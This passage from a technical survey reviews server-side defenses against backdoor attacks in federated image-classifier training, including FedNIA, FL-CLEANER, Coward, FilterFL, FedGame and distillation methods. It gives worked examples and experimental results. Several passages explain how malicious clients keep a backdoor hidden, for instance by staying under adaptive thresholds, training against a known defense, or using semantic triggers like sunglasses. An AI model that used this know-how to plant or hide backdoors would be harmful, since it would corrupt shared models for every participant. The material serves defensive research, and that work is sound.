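Alharbi and colleagues report that the rule caught every malicious client when 40% of clients were malicious. This is possible only if at least three of the 12 malicious clients scored among the lowest nine, and the rule must also have dropped at least six of the 18 honest clients. A wider band, from about the 13th to the 88th percentile, kept more honest clients but caught only 75% of the malicious ones at α = 0.9 and 56% at α = 0.5.

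Few papers compare generated images directly with clean data, but Alharbi and colleagues also ran SD-CSFL with real CIFAR-10 images held out from training. Real images gave slightly better accuracy, and both versions did well against backdoors. When client data was uneven, an unbalanced set of generated images led to lower accuracy and a higher ASR than a balanced one. The mix of classes also mattered for FLTrust's root dataset. Screening with SD-CSFL took about 19 seconds per round, excluding the time to generate the images.

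Wrongly excluded clients also don't receive the next global model and keep training their old one. Alharbi and colleagues tried sending them a slightly noisy copy instead, which kept them synchronized with the global model but slightly raised the attack success rate in some cases.

### Looking inside the network

A model's internal activations may be abnormal even when its final prediction looks normal. FedNIA averages each local model's activations over the 100 noise inputs, layer by layer. The server trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the activations of the current global model. It then passes each local model's activations through the autoencoder. A poor reconstruction means that the local model responds to noise differently from the global model. The server excludes clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations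 above the mean.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on handwritten characters, clothing and CIFAR-10, with 50 clients at α = 0.5 and up to 20% of the clients malicious. They report that it resisted backdoors better than the alternatives on all three datasets. However, their significance test found no significant difference between FedNIA and RFA, an older method that needs no inputs because it replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Their backdoors were also weak, since a single malicious client had almost no effect even on plain averaging.

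Because the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean error, it can never exclude 20% or more of the clients in a round, and 20% was the highest share of malicious clients that Hallaji and colleagues tested. Suppose that 45 honest models have an error of 1 and five malicious ones have an error of 11. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so the threshold is 8 and the server excludes all five malicious models. With 40 honest and ten malicious models, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4, so the threshold is 11 and the malicious models pass because their error does not exceed it. They would still pass with a larger error, because the threshold would rise with it.

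The FedNIA experiments also include attackers described as adaptive, but these attackers knew nothing about the server's defense. An attacker who knew of FedNIA could train a model to respond normally to noise while keeping the backdoor, and no experiment tests the method against this. The method's reference is also a weakness, because if a backdoor has already entered the global model, the autoencoder learns the backdoored activations as normal.

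FL-CLEANER uses activations on real images and has the most detailed backdoor results of these methods. It needs a small clean validation set, so it shows what a similar procedure can do with better inputs. The server trains a copy of the initial model on 250 test images, or 500 when it expects backdoors, records the activations over several passes, and trains an autoencoder on them to recognize normal activations. In each round, it accepts clients in order of reconstruction error, starting with the lowest, until it reaches a large gap. If there is no such gap, it accepts everyone. Ben Ghali and colleagues report that this wrongly excluded fewer than 1% of honest clients, whereas cutting at the average error excludes almost half of them when there is no attack.

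The tests used two backdoor attacks, with 30% of 100 clients malicious and α = 1. In the first attack, the malicious clients each plant a different piece of the trigger. In the second, Neurotoxin, they change only parameters that honest clients rarely update.

| Dataset and attack | ASR, no defense | Clean accuracy, no defense | ASR, FL-CLEANER | Clean accuracy, FL-CLEANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
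| Digits, split trigger | 95.4% | 21.2% | 0.2% | 95.0% |
| Digits, Neurotoxin | 9.1% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Clothing, split trigger | 6.1% | 65.8% | 0.2% | 67.2% |
| Clothing, Neurotoxin | 100% | 59.6% | 0.3% | 69.1% |

Two of the four attacks barely worked even without a defense. The split trigger on digits did work, but it also cut clean accuracy to 21.2%, so anyone using the model would have noticed a problem. A careful attacker would keep clean accuracy high, and only the Neurotoxin attack on clothing comes close to that. Ben Ghali and colleagues also tried a more uneven split, with only two classes per client, but the attackers struggled to plant a backdoor there, so the table gives little evidence about strongly uneven data.

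They left DeepSight out of the comparison because its design can let one or several malicious clients through. That would defeat the defense against an attack that needs only one bad update to ruin the model, but it matters less for a backdoor that needs several malicious clients in a round to survive averaging.

### Planting a marker and watching how it changes

These methods all assume that malicious models stand out, which is unreliable when data is uneven. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and α = 0.3. The one malicious client, which used a pixel trigger, sent updates that were slightly smaller than most honest ones and pointed in an unremarkable direction. The honest clients that detectors wrongly flagged tended to have large and variable updates.

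The server can screen clients without comparing them with one another by changing the global model before sending it out and then checking how each client's training affected the change. In BackdoorIndicator, which Li and colleagues credit with introducing this approach, the server takes images from outside the task, such as street signs for an animal classifier, gives each a random label from the task, and trains the global model to reproduce these labels. Honest training tends to erase the planted labels because nothing in the clients' data supports them, while backdoor training tends to preserve those that match the attacker's target class. For each class, the server measures how often each returned model still gives the planted labels, and it flags a client if the rate for any class exceeds a threshold.

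Neural networks do not spread their answers evenly over unfamiliar images, so the server can flag honest clients by mistake. For example, a server might label 100 of its 1,000 street signs "frog". If an honest client's model happens to call 90% of all street signs frogs, it will score about 90% on those 100 images without having learned any planted label, and the server will flag it. Li and colleagues examined five clients from one round and found that honest clients' models could score this high even when the server had planted nothing. Planting the labels pushed more classes over the threshold.

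Coward reverses the test. The server again trains the global model on unrelated images, but gives them fixed class labels. It also plants its own backdoor as a marker, training the model to assign a chosen class to unrelated images that contain a certain pattern. Li and colleagues found that planting a second, different backdoor strongly weakens an earlier one, so a malicious client's training damages the server's marker, while honest training should leave it in place.

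| | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|
| What the server plants | Random task labels on unrelated images | Fixed labels on unrelated images, plus a pattern that leads to a chosen class |
| Effect of honest training | Erases the planted labels | Leaves the pattern's effect in place |
| Effect of backdoor training | Preserves labels that match the target class | Weakens the pattern's effect |
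| The server flags a client if | Accuracy on the planted labels is high | Accuracy on the pattern is low |

In Coward, a high score now counts in the client's favor, so an honest client is less likely to be excluded for having a model that gives the same answer to most unrelated images. The same bias could in principle protect a malicious client whose model happens to prefer the class the server chose for the marker. The fixed labels for images without the pattern are meant to make such random preferences rarer.

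Li and colleagues report that Coward detected malicious clients more accurately than earlier methods and withstood the adaptive attacks they tried. Their account of BackdoorIndicator's weakness comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but the bias they describe would affect any detector that relies on a model's raw predictions on unrelated images. The amount of local training should affect the two detectors in opposite ways. If honest clients train only briefly, BackdoorIndicator's planted labels may survive in their models and cause it to flag them, whereas long training may wear away Coward's marker and make honest clients look malicious.

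## Recovering the trigger from the models alone

A backdoored model misbehaves only when an input carries the trigger, so screening with ordinary inputs can find only indirect signs. A server that knew the trigger could add it to any image and see which local models respond. Trigger inversion can recover the trigger, but Neural Cleanse searches for it using clean images. In *FLIP* (2022), honest clients run trigger inversion on their own data, then train on images that carry the recovered triggers but keep their correct labels. To run the search itself, a server needs a substitute for clean images.

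### Starting the search from noise

In a Neural Cleanse search, the patch has to outweigh the features already in the image. On the photograph of the dog in the earlier example, the model scores "dog" at 4 and "bird" at 1. A patch of ordinary bird features has to cover a large part of the image to close that gap, while the attacker's trigger needs only a few pixels. Random noise has no dog features to outweigh. If the model scores every class at about 1 on noise, a small patch may be enough to make any class win, and the target class no longer stands out.

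The server can get more useful inputs by synthesizing them. It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the model *f* assigns the image to a chosen class *k*:

$$\hat{x}_k = \arg\min_{x}\; \ell\big(f(x),\, k\big) + R(x)$$

The penalty *R* discourages patterns that no real image would contain, such as large jumps between neighboring pixels. The model classifies the resulting image as class *k* with high confidence, which a patch must again overcome to change the prediction. If the target class is "bird", the easiest way to make a backdoored model predict it may be to draw the trigger, so the synthesized image may show the trigger instead of a bird. Such an image can't serve as a clean input, but it is useful evidence of what the trigger looks like.

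Researchers first developed data-free detectors for single models from untrusted sources. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Ren Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that starts from random noise and searches for a small pattern that strongly raises the network's internal activations. It then measures how much the pattern raises each class's logit. In a backdoored model, the pattern tends to excite the neurons that respond to the trigger, and one class's logit rises far more than the others.

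*FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) optimizes intermediate activations instead of pixels. It splits the network in two and, for each class, finds a set of artificial activations that the second part assigns to that class. An unusually high probability for one other class on these activations suggests that the network contains a shortcut to it. Fu and colleagues designed the method to detect more complex backdoors, including those that work only on inputs from certain classes.

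Both detectors examine a single model and compare each of its classes with the others. A federated server also has the previous global model, so it can look for what changed during the round.

### FilterFL: what did the global model learn this round?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, built a defense on this comparison that uses no outside images. Their 2025 paper, *FilterFL*, gave the defense its name and kept the same basic design. The formulas and figures below come from the 2023 version.

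Yang and colleagues started with a small experiment on handwritten digits. They trained two copies of a trained model for one more round, one on clean data and the other on data with a backdoor that targets the digit 2. For each copy, they then generated images that the original model could not classify but the copy could. Only the backdoored model's image for "2" contained the trigger pattern.

In each round of FilterFL, the server first averages all the local models into a provisional global model. For comparison, it also keeps the global model it sent out at the start of the round. The rest of the procedure has three stages.

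**Stage one: extracting what is new.** A generator produces one image $x_c$ for each class *c*. The two global models stay fixed and serve as its judges. Let $p_{old}(x)$ and $p_{new}(x)$ be the class probabilities that the old and the provisional model give an image. The server trains the generator to minimize

$$L_1 = \sum_{c} \Big[\, \gamma\, \mathrm{std}\big(p_{old}(x_c)\big) + (1-\gamma)\big(1 - p_{new}(x_c)_c\big) \Big]$$

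The first term is the standard deviation of the old model's probabilities across the classes, which is zero when every class gets the same probability. The second term is small when the provisional model confidently assigns the image to class *c*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

Yang and colleagues do not report their γ, so the table uses γ = 0.5 for illustration. It shows four candidate images for the class "bird" in a ten-class task, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine classes.

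| Candidate image | Old model's probability for "bird" | Provisional model's probability for "bird" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern learned this round | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Pattern the old model partly recognized | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary bird features | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Meaningless noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the standard deviation is 0.17, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.13. The newly learned pattern has the lowest loss, as intended, but ordinary bird features still score much better than noise. If the model has learned nothing new about birds in a round, training the generator will steer it toward an ordinary bird. Early in federated training, much of what the model newly learns about birds is legitimate.

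**Stage two: filtering out ordinary knowledge.** A trigger does something that ordinary features do not, which is to change the classification of almost any image it appears on. A second generator therefore produces a candidate trigger $t_c$ for each class. The server adds $t_c$ to the stage-one images of all the other classes and subtracts it from the image of class *c* itself:

$$x'_k = x_k + t_c \;\; (k \neq c), \qquad x'_c = x_c - t_c$$

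The loss for the second generator has three terms:

$$L_2 = \sum_{c} \Big[\, \gamma\, \underset{k}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \mathrm{std}\big(p_{old}(x'_k)\big) + \lambda\, \underset{k \neq c}{\mathrm{mean}}\big(1 - p_{new}(x'_k)_c\big) + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\, p_{new}(x'_c)_c \Big]$$

As before, the first term limits the search to patterns the old model has not learned. The second term is small when adding the candidate causes images of other classes to be classified as *c*, and the third is small when removing the candidate from the image of class *c* stops it from being classified as *c*.

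Suppose each of the three terms has a weight of one third. A real trigger might leave the old model undecided (a term of 0), turn other images into birds with an average probability of 0.95 (a term of 0.05), and leave the bird image at 0.15 after subtraction, for a loss of 0.07. A patch of feathers might give 0.05 for the first term, turn other images into birds with a probability of only 0.3 (a term of 0.7), and leave the bird image at 0.2, for a loss of 0.32. Yang and colleagues found the same contrast in the digits experiment. When they overlaid the recovered trigger on images of other digits, the backdoored model classified them all as "2", but overlaying a real 2 did not have this effect.

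In the third stage, the server tests every local model on every candidate trigger. It excludes any model that assigns a candidate to that candidate's class with confidence above 0.5, then averages the remaining models into the new global model.

The threshold in stage three is fixed, so FilterFL can in principle exclude nine clients out of ten. SD-CSFL and FedNIA set their cutoffs from each round's scores and let malicious clients through once there are too many.

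The first two stages need only global models, so they could run under secure aggregation, but the third needs each local model. A server that receives only the sum could discard a whole round when it finds a trigger, but with ten malicious clients among 100 it could lose about two-thirds of rounds. Yang and colleagues did not test this variant.

### How well FilterFL worked

Yang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, with ten clients per round and α = 0.5. The malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them. On CIFAR-10, FilterFL reduced the ASR from 92.80% to 2.48%. A model trained without any attack had an ASR of 2.51%, so FilterFL left no measurable backdoor. Clean accuracy was 85.46% with FilterFL, against 85.52% with no attack. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-100, FilterFL reduced the ASR from more than 99% to less than 1%.

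The method still worked with more malicious clients. On handwritten digits with 80% of the clients malicious, its ASR was 0.85%, compared with at least 99.8% for every competing method. Clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 93.8%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small number of honest clients left to learn from.

FilterFL also kept the ASR at or below 2.3% on CIFAR-10 against Neurotoxin and attacks that split the trigger among clients. Training the generators added about 3.9 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.3 seconds for one client's normal training. When Yang and colleagues cut generator training from ten passes to two, the ASR rose from 0.6% to 87.6% at α = 0.1.

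Uneven data shows why stage two is necessary. The table gives results on traffic signs with and without it.

| Client data | ASR, no defense | Accuracy, full FilterFL | ASR, full FilterFL | Accuracy without stage two | ASR without stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 99.76% | 96.36% | 0.11% | 85.51% | 0.13% |
| α = 1 | 99.75% | 95.57% | 0.14% | 71.20% | 1.32% |
| α = 0.5 | 99.60% | 95.45% | 0.14% | 94.68% | 41.61% |
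| α = 0.1 | 98.79% | 96.04% | 0.48% | 93.31% | 89.69% |

Without stage two, the server mistakes ordinary new knowledge for triggers. When data is even or only mildly uneven, it wrongly excludes honest clients, and accuracy drops. When data is very uneven (α = 0.1), it misses so many backdoored models that the defense barely works, even though clean accuracy remains high.

The results depend heavily on the confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, raising it slightly above 0.5 let backdoored models in, and lowering it excluded benign ones.

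| Threshold | Accuracy, α = 0.5 | ASR, α = 0.5 | Accuracy, α = 0.1 | ASR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65.34% | 3.63% | 45.63% | 8.31% |
| 0.3 | 81.89% | 2.57% | 62.45% | 7.66% |
| 0.5 | 85.46% | 2.48% | 72.63% | 7.42% |
| 0.6 | 84.58% | 15.87% | 75.45% | 45.52% |
| 0.7 | 84.97% | 62.34% | 76.69% | 91.23% |

Yang and colleagues chose 0.5 after seeing these figures. An operator cannot measure the ASR and would have to trust that 0.5 also suits a different task. Tuning the threshold on clean accuracy could lead to a worse choice. At α = 0.1, accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.7, where the backdoor works on nine out of ten triggered images.

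### FedGame: street signs in place of photographs

Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *FedGame*, also recover a trigger on the server, but they let it start from real images. The server averages all the local models into an auxiliary model that no client ever receives and runs Neural Cleanse on it, which yields one trigger and one target class. It then adds this trigger to each image in its dataset *D* and counts how often each local model $f_i$ answers with the target class $y$. The client's "genuine score" is

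$$p_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[ f_i(x \oplus \delta) = y \big]$$

Here δ is the recovered trigger, ⊕ means adding it to an image, and the bracket is 1 if the model predicts the target class and 0 otherwise. The server uses the scores to weight the clients' updates in the average, as FLTrust does with its trust scores, but it does not rescale the updates.

Suppose the server has 1,000 images and ten clients, six of them malicious. The recovered trigger pushes 970 images into the target class on each backdoored model and 60 on each honest one, so each malicious client scores 0.03 and each honest client 0.94. Together the six malicious clients get 0.18 / 3.94, or 4.6% of the total weight, instead of the 60% they would have under plain averaging.

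This procedure does not use the images' labels, so the images do not have to come from the task. Jia and colleagues gave the server either 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that no client held or 5,000 photographs of street signs. For handwritten digits, they used 6,000 pictures of clothing instead. They simulated ten clients, six of which were malicious and inflated their updates.

| Defense, CIFAR-10 with uneven data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
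|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 80.25% | 9.67% |
| Plain averaging | 75.35% | 99.92% |
| FLTrust, CIFAR-10 images | 75.08% | 99.82% |
| FedGame, CIFAR-10 images | 73.88% | 11.76% |
| FedGame, street signs | 73.57% | 12.03% |

The attack success rate of 9.67% for a model that nobody attacked suggests that Jia and colleagues counted test images that already belong to the target class. A result near 10% therefore means almost nothing of the backdoor is left. The street signs worked about as well as the real images, which strongly supports using data from another task to search for the trigger. FedGame's clean accuracy was more than six points lower than without an attack, probably in part because the global model learned from only four clients.

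The recovered trigger does not have to be accurate. Under the default attack settings, the ASR rose only to 13.23% when Jia and colleagues stopped the search after 20 steps instead of 100, and it was 9.71% when the server's dataset was 1% of the size of the clients' data.

FedGame is named for a game in which the attacker and the defense adapt to each other. The simulated attacker estimates its own score and chooses how many triggered examples to train on, since more of them strengthen the backdoor but lower the score. FedGame withstood this attacker, and also attackers that replaced clean examples with triggered ones instead of adding them (10.69% on CIFAR-10) or optimized the trigger's pattern (12.43%). These are better adaptive tests than most defenses have had, but none of the attackers tried to mislead the trigger search. Jia and colleagues also prove that the attacked model stays close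 to the one that would have been trained without an attack. Like the proof for FLTrust, theirs assumes a strongly convex loss.

### The meta-Stackelberg defense: practicing on simulated attacks

FilterFL and FedGame apply the same rules in every round. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a policy, a small neural network that takes the current global model as input and chooses three settings for how the server combines the updates and cleans the resulting model. As in any Stackelberg game, one player, here the defender, commits to a strategy first and the other responds. The simulated attacker learns its best response by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

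The practice runs take place before the real training, so the server needs data to simulate clients. Li and colleagues give it 100 handwritten digits or 200 CIFAR-10 images drawn at random from the clients' own data, and a generative model produces as many more as the simulation requires. The defense depends on a clean validation set, although it is sometimes grouped with methods that use generated data. Li and colleagues found that training the model directly on this small or generated dataset gave low accuracy, so they use the data only to train the policy.

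The policy was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. With one fixed trigger and five malicious clients, the attack success rate was 100% under plain averaging and FLTrust and 1.4% under the learned policy, averaged over the first 500 rounds. With a split trigger and 20 malicious clients, it was 78% under plain averaging, 80% under FLTrust and 28% under the policy. The policy had already been trained on both types of attack.

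A second set of experiments used a stronger attacker that had learned to attack each defense, and varied what the server knew.

- When the server knew the trigger and the target class and practiced on the clients' real data, it eliminated the backdoor and kept accuracy high.
- When it knew the trigger but not the target class, results were unstable, because the policy sometimes defended the wrong class.
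- When it knew the target class but not the trigger, it practiced on the worst triggers it could generate. The ASR was still nearly 50% at the end of training.

Li and colleagues improved on the last two results by letting the server reconstruct the trigger during the real training. The server also reconstructed some of the clients' data from their updates. They report that this reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%. They blur the reconstructed data to protect privacy, but the server has already recovered it by then, which is the leak that secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

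The three defenses therefore need very different things from the server, although all of them recover or imitate triggers.

| Defense | Data on the server | Models the server must see | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFL | None; both generators start from random numbers | Old global model and every local model | No |
| FedGame | Real images, from the task or from another one | Every local model | No |
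| Meta-Stackelberg | 100 or 200 examples from the clients, plus generated ones | Every update during the real training | Yes, to simulate client training |

Only FilterFL meets the strictest reading of "no clean data". FedGame comes close, since an operator can easily find photographs of something unrelated.

### A clean starting point and a fast-learned trigger

FilterFL works only if the old global model is free of the backdoor, an assumption Yang and colleagues state. If the old model already assigns triggered images to "bird" with a probability of 0.9, the trigger's loss in stage one is 0.18, the same as for ordinary bird features in the first table, so the trigger no longer counts as new. Honest clients also start training from the backdoored model, so their local models will probably respond to the trigger as well, in which case stage three can no longer separate them from the malicious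 ones.

FedGame has a similar problem, although it does not compare old and new models. If all ten local models respond to the trigger on 97% of the images, every client scores 0.03. Because FedGame weights clients by their relative scores, all ten get equal weight and the defense becomes plain averaging. An operator should therefore run either defense from the first round and start from a model of known origin.

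Under the tested conditions, FilterFL protected its own starting point well. On CIFAR-10, after 2,000 rounds at α = 0.1, its ASR was 7.42%, compared with 6.50% for an unattacked model. If backdoored models had often passed the filter, the backdoor would have built up over so many rounds.

FilterFL also assumes that a model learns a trigger faster than it learns the normal task, so that one round is enough to make the trigger visible. Yang and colleagues base this on earlier research and their digits experiment. In their CIFAR-10 tests, half of each malicious client's training data carried the trigger. Malicious clients also made six passes over their data while honest clients made two, though the malicious clients used a lower learning rate. The experiments do not cover backdoors that grow slowly over many rounds. Such a backdoor would add only a small difference between the old and new models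 in each round, which would weaken the signal in stage one.

The 2023 paper also doesn't test FilterFL against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get around it. This is a serious gap because, according to *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), no defense against federated backdoors has yet proven effective against all attacks, including adaptive ones. That paper introduces an attack that optimizes the malicious update with full knowledge of the other clients' updates and the server's aggregation rule, which is the worst case for a defender. The sharp rise in ASR at a threshold of 0.6 suggests that FilterFL has little margin at 0.5.

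### Triggers that are not patches

The searches also make assumptions about what a trigger looks like. FedGame inherits Neural Cleanse's difficulty with large triggers, and Jia and colleagues tested patches only up to 6 by 6 pixels. In FilterFL, the candidate trigger can cover the whole image, but stage two adds the same pattern to every image and then subtracts it. The effect of a trigger that bends the image slightly or changes its colors depends on the image, so no single added pattern reproduces it exactly.

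FedGame can use other trigger search methods. When Jia and colleagues replaced Neural Cleanse with FeatureRE, which looks for triggers in the network's internal features as well as in pixels, the ASR was 10.36%. They used their default trigger, so the test shows that FedGame works with FeatureRE but provides little evidence about harder triggers.

Semantic triggers, which are natural features like the racing stripe on a car, are even harder to recover. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses as the trigger for a hair-color classifier and a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign for a traffic-sign classifier. With 10% to 20% of clients malicious, they report high attack success rates and good clean accuracy under every aggregation rule they tested, including FilterFL.

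Sunglasses violate several of these assumptions. Their position, size and angle change with the face, so no fixed picture has the same effect on every photograph. The old global model was probably trained on honest clients' photographs of people in sunglasses, so only the link between sunglasses and a hair color is new. That link may be a much fainter change than a patch that appears in no honest client's data.

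The attack by Herath and colleagues also keeps each malicious update close to the global model, so the result does not show how much of the attack's success comes from the trigger alone. Even so, the 0.14% attack success rate under FilterFL on traffic signs applies to pixel patches, and an operator cannot assume the same protection against a sticker or a pair of glasses.

Recovering semantic triggers can also penalize honest clients. If most of the people in sunglasses in one client's photographs happen to be blond, its model may learn the same link without any attack. A server that recovered "sunglasses" as a trigger for "blond" would then exclude or down-weight that client. The server cannot tell from the models alone whether a client planted the association or had it in its photographs by chance.

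## Distilling the client models on unlabeled data

FilterFL and FedGame decide how much each client model counts and then average the parameters. A server can also combine the models by knowledge distillation, with the local models as teachers and the global model as the student. It runs every local model on the same unlabeled inputs, averages their scores, and trains the global model to reproduce that average. In principle this makes an attack harder, because a backdoor has to show up in the averaged scores to be passed on. But most versions start the global model from the averaged parameters, which can already contain the backdoor.

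### FedDF: training on the average answer

Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, introduced the procedure as FedDF. They wanted better accuracy. Plain averaging suffers when clients hold uneven data, and it cannot combine networks of different designs at all. They tested no attacks and left security methods out of their comparisons. One round works as follows:

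1. The server collects the local models and averages their parameters, as in federated averaging. The averaged model becomes the student.
2. It draws a batch of 128 unlabeled inputs.
3. Each local model computes its logits for every input, and the server averages them, giving every model equal weight.
4. The server adjusts the student so that its class probabilities move toward those of the averaged logits.
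5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 10,000 times and sends the student out as the new global model.

For a batch *B*, the student's parameters *w* minimize

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(\bar{z}(x)\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(f(x; w)\big)\Big), \qquad \bar{z}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k \in S_t} f\big(x; w_{t+1}^k\big)$$

Here $f(x; w)$ is the list of logits that a model with parameters *w* outputs for input *x*, and σ is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If the teachers' average gives "dog" 90% and "bird" 10% while the student gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23.

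Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 clients, eight per round, at α = 0.1. The unlabeled inputs came from CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 other classes. Their method, FedDF, reached 75% accuracy in 39 rounds, while plain averaging took 325.

FedDF also used labeled data in these tests. The server stopped distilling once accuracy on a validation set had not improved for 1,000 steps. For CIFAR-10, that set held 5,000 clean labeled images, which is 10% of the original training set and 50 times the size of FLTrust's root dataset. A server without labeled data would have to fix the number of steps in advance. This may not reduce accuracy much, since 100 steps gave satisfactory results in a test on CIFAR-100.

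### A vote on a triggered photograph

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) explains that FedDF came to count as a backdoor defense because earlier work had shown that distillation can remove backdoors from single models, and researchers expected the same in federated learning. The teachers' averaged outputs can still carry the backdoor, even though most of FedDF's teachers come from honest clients.

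Suppose that a server distills from ten local models, three of them backdoored, and that one of the unlabeled images shows a dog with the trigger. The target class is again "bird".

| | Logit for "dog" | Logit for "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 7 honest models | 5 | 0 |
| Each of 3 backdoored models | 0 | 12 |
| Mean of all ten | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Median of all ten | 5 | 0 |

The mean favors "bird" by a tenth of a point. Considering only these two classes, the student would learn to give "bird" a probability of 52%. The median leaves "dog" at 5 and "bird" at 0, which corresponds to 99% for "dog". Logits have no upper limit, so even with nine honest models, a single backdoored one could make the mean favor "bird" by giving it a logit above 45. The median still favors "dog" as long as fewer than half the teachers are backdoored.

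### Images without the trigger

The example is unusual because the trigger appears in the unlabeled data. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, all ten teachers predict "dog", so the mean and the median agree. The student is never trained on the backdoored teachers' response to the trigger, but it is not trained against that response either.

The student's starting point then matters a great deal, because distillation changes the student only where it disagrees with the teachers. FedDF starts from the average of all the local models, and the earlier example of the dog and the bird showed that this average can already contain a working backdoor. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each class's logit is the student's probability minus the teachers' probability. If both give the same probabilities, such as 99% for "dog", the gradient is zero, so the parameters don't change and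 the backdoor remains. Fine-tuning on clean data has the same weakness.

In practice, students do not match their teachers perfectly, so distillation changes the parameters somewhat and may accidentally damage the backdoor. The amount of damage depends on how much the parameters have to change and on whether ordinary images activate the neurons that the trigger uses.

A student that started from the previous global model would avoid inheriting this round's malicious parameters, if the previous model was clean. Lin and colleagues tried this starting point for other reasons and found that starting from the averaged model gave noticeably better accuracy. A student with random parameters would inherit nothing, but it would have to learn the whole task from the teachers' answers in every round.

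The teachers' predictions on ordinary images could also carry faint traces of the backdoor. Some unlabeled images may contain something that resembles the trigger, especially if the trigger is a natural feature such as a racing stripe, and the backdoored teachers would lean toward the target class on those images. An attacker who can add images to a public dataset could deliberately include some that contain the trigger.

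### FedRAD: medians and client weights

*FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González et al., 2021) trains the student on the median of the clients' logits instead of the mean, and also changes how the server averages the clients' parameters to get the student's starting point. For each unlabeled image and each class, the server gives a point to the client whose logit is the median. Each client's weight in the average is its share of the points, adjusted for the size of its dataset. A client whose logits are usually extreme gets few points, so it has little influence on both the starting point and the median logits.

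Sturluson and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 30 clients for 30 rounds, and the server's unlabeled images were also digits. Some attackers added heavy random noise to their parameters, and others relabeled all their training images as "0". The table gives the share of test images that the global model misclassified, averaged over five runs. Several of the higher error rates varied by 20 or 30 percentage points between runs.

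| Method | 10 mislabeling clients, even data | 10 mislabeling clients, α = 0.5 | 10 mislabeling clients, α = 0.1 | 10 noisy clients, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 17.3% | 74.9% | 38.1% | 90.1% |
| FedDF | 65.2% | 76.1% | 61.5% | 89.7% |
| FedDF with medians | 8.3% | 9.2% | 16.7% | 90.1% |
| FedRAD | 5.9% | 6.6% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| FedRAD using only noise | 90.2% | 73.5% | 59.5% | 13.1% |

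When data was split evenly across clients, FedDF did worse than plain averaging against the mislabeling clients, as one would expect if a few very confident teachers dominate the mean. Replacing the mean with the median fixed most of this. Weighting the clients helped most against the noisy clients, whose parameters would otherwise have ruined the starting point for distillation.

The last row replaces the server's digits with uniform random noise. This stopped the noisy clients about as well as real digits did, because a model with scrambled parameters gives extreme answers on any input. It failed against the mislabeling clients. With even data, the error was 90.2% in every run, exactly the error of a model that answers "0" to every test image. Honest models have learned nothing consistent about noise, so their answers on it probably don't form the reliable majority that the median needs.

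These attacks are easier to notice than a backdoor. A client that has relabeled everything as "0" misclassifies ordinary digits, so its logits stand out from the honest ones. A backdoored client classifies ordinary images correctly, so it would collect points at roughly the normal rate, and its parameters would enter the student's starting point at nearly full weight.

The median also suppresses what only a few honest clients have learned, much as it suppresses a backdoor. Suppose that only three of ten clients have trained on images of trucks. Given a photograph of a truck, those three models each score "truck" 9 and "car" 1, while the other seven each score "truck" 0 and "car" 3. The mean favors "truck", 2.7 to 2.4, but the median favors "car", 3 to 0. FedRAD lost little accuracy on digits. Without attackers at α = 0.1, it misclassified 9.4% of images and plain averaging misclassified 9.1%.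 Fang and Chen measured a larger loss on CIFAR-10 without an attack, where accuracy was 71.7% with plain averaging, 70.0% with FedDF and 68.6% with FedRAD.

### How far malicious clients can move the predictions

In some systems, clients share predictions instead of parameters. Each client trains its model, applies it to a public unlabeled dataset and sends the server the class probabilities. The server averages them and trains its own model on the averages. In *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) worked out how much malicious clients can do in such a system, which they call FedDistill.

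If a share β of the clients is malicious, the average prediction for an image is

$$\bar{p} = (1-\beta)\,\bar{p}_H + \beta\,\bar{p}_M$$

where $\bar{p}_H$ is the average of the honest clients and $\bar{p}_M$ that of the malicious ones. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one, so two such lists can never be more than √2 apart. The malicious clients change the gradient, the direction in which the server adjusts its model, by at most a constant times β√2:

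$$\big\|\nabla L(\bar{p}_H) - \nabla L(\bar{p})\big\| \;\le\; C\beta\,\big\|\bar{p}_H - \bar{p}_M\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,C\beta$$

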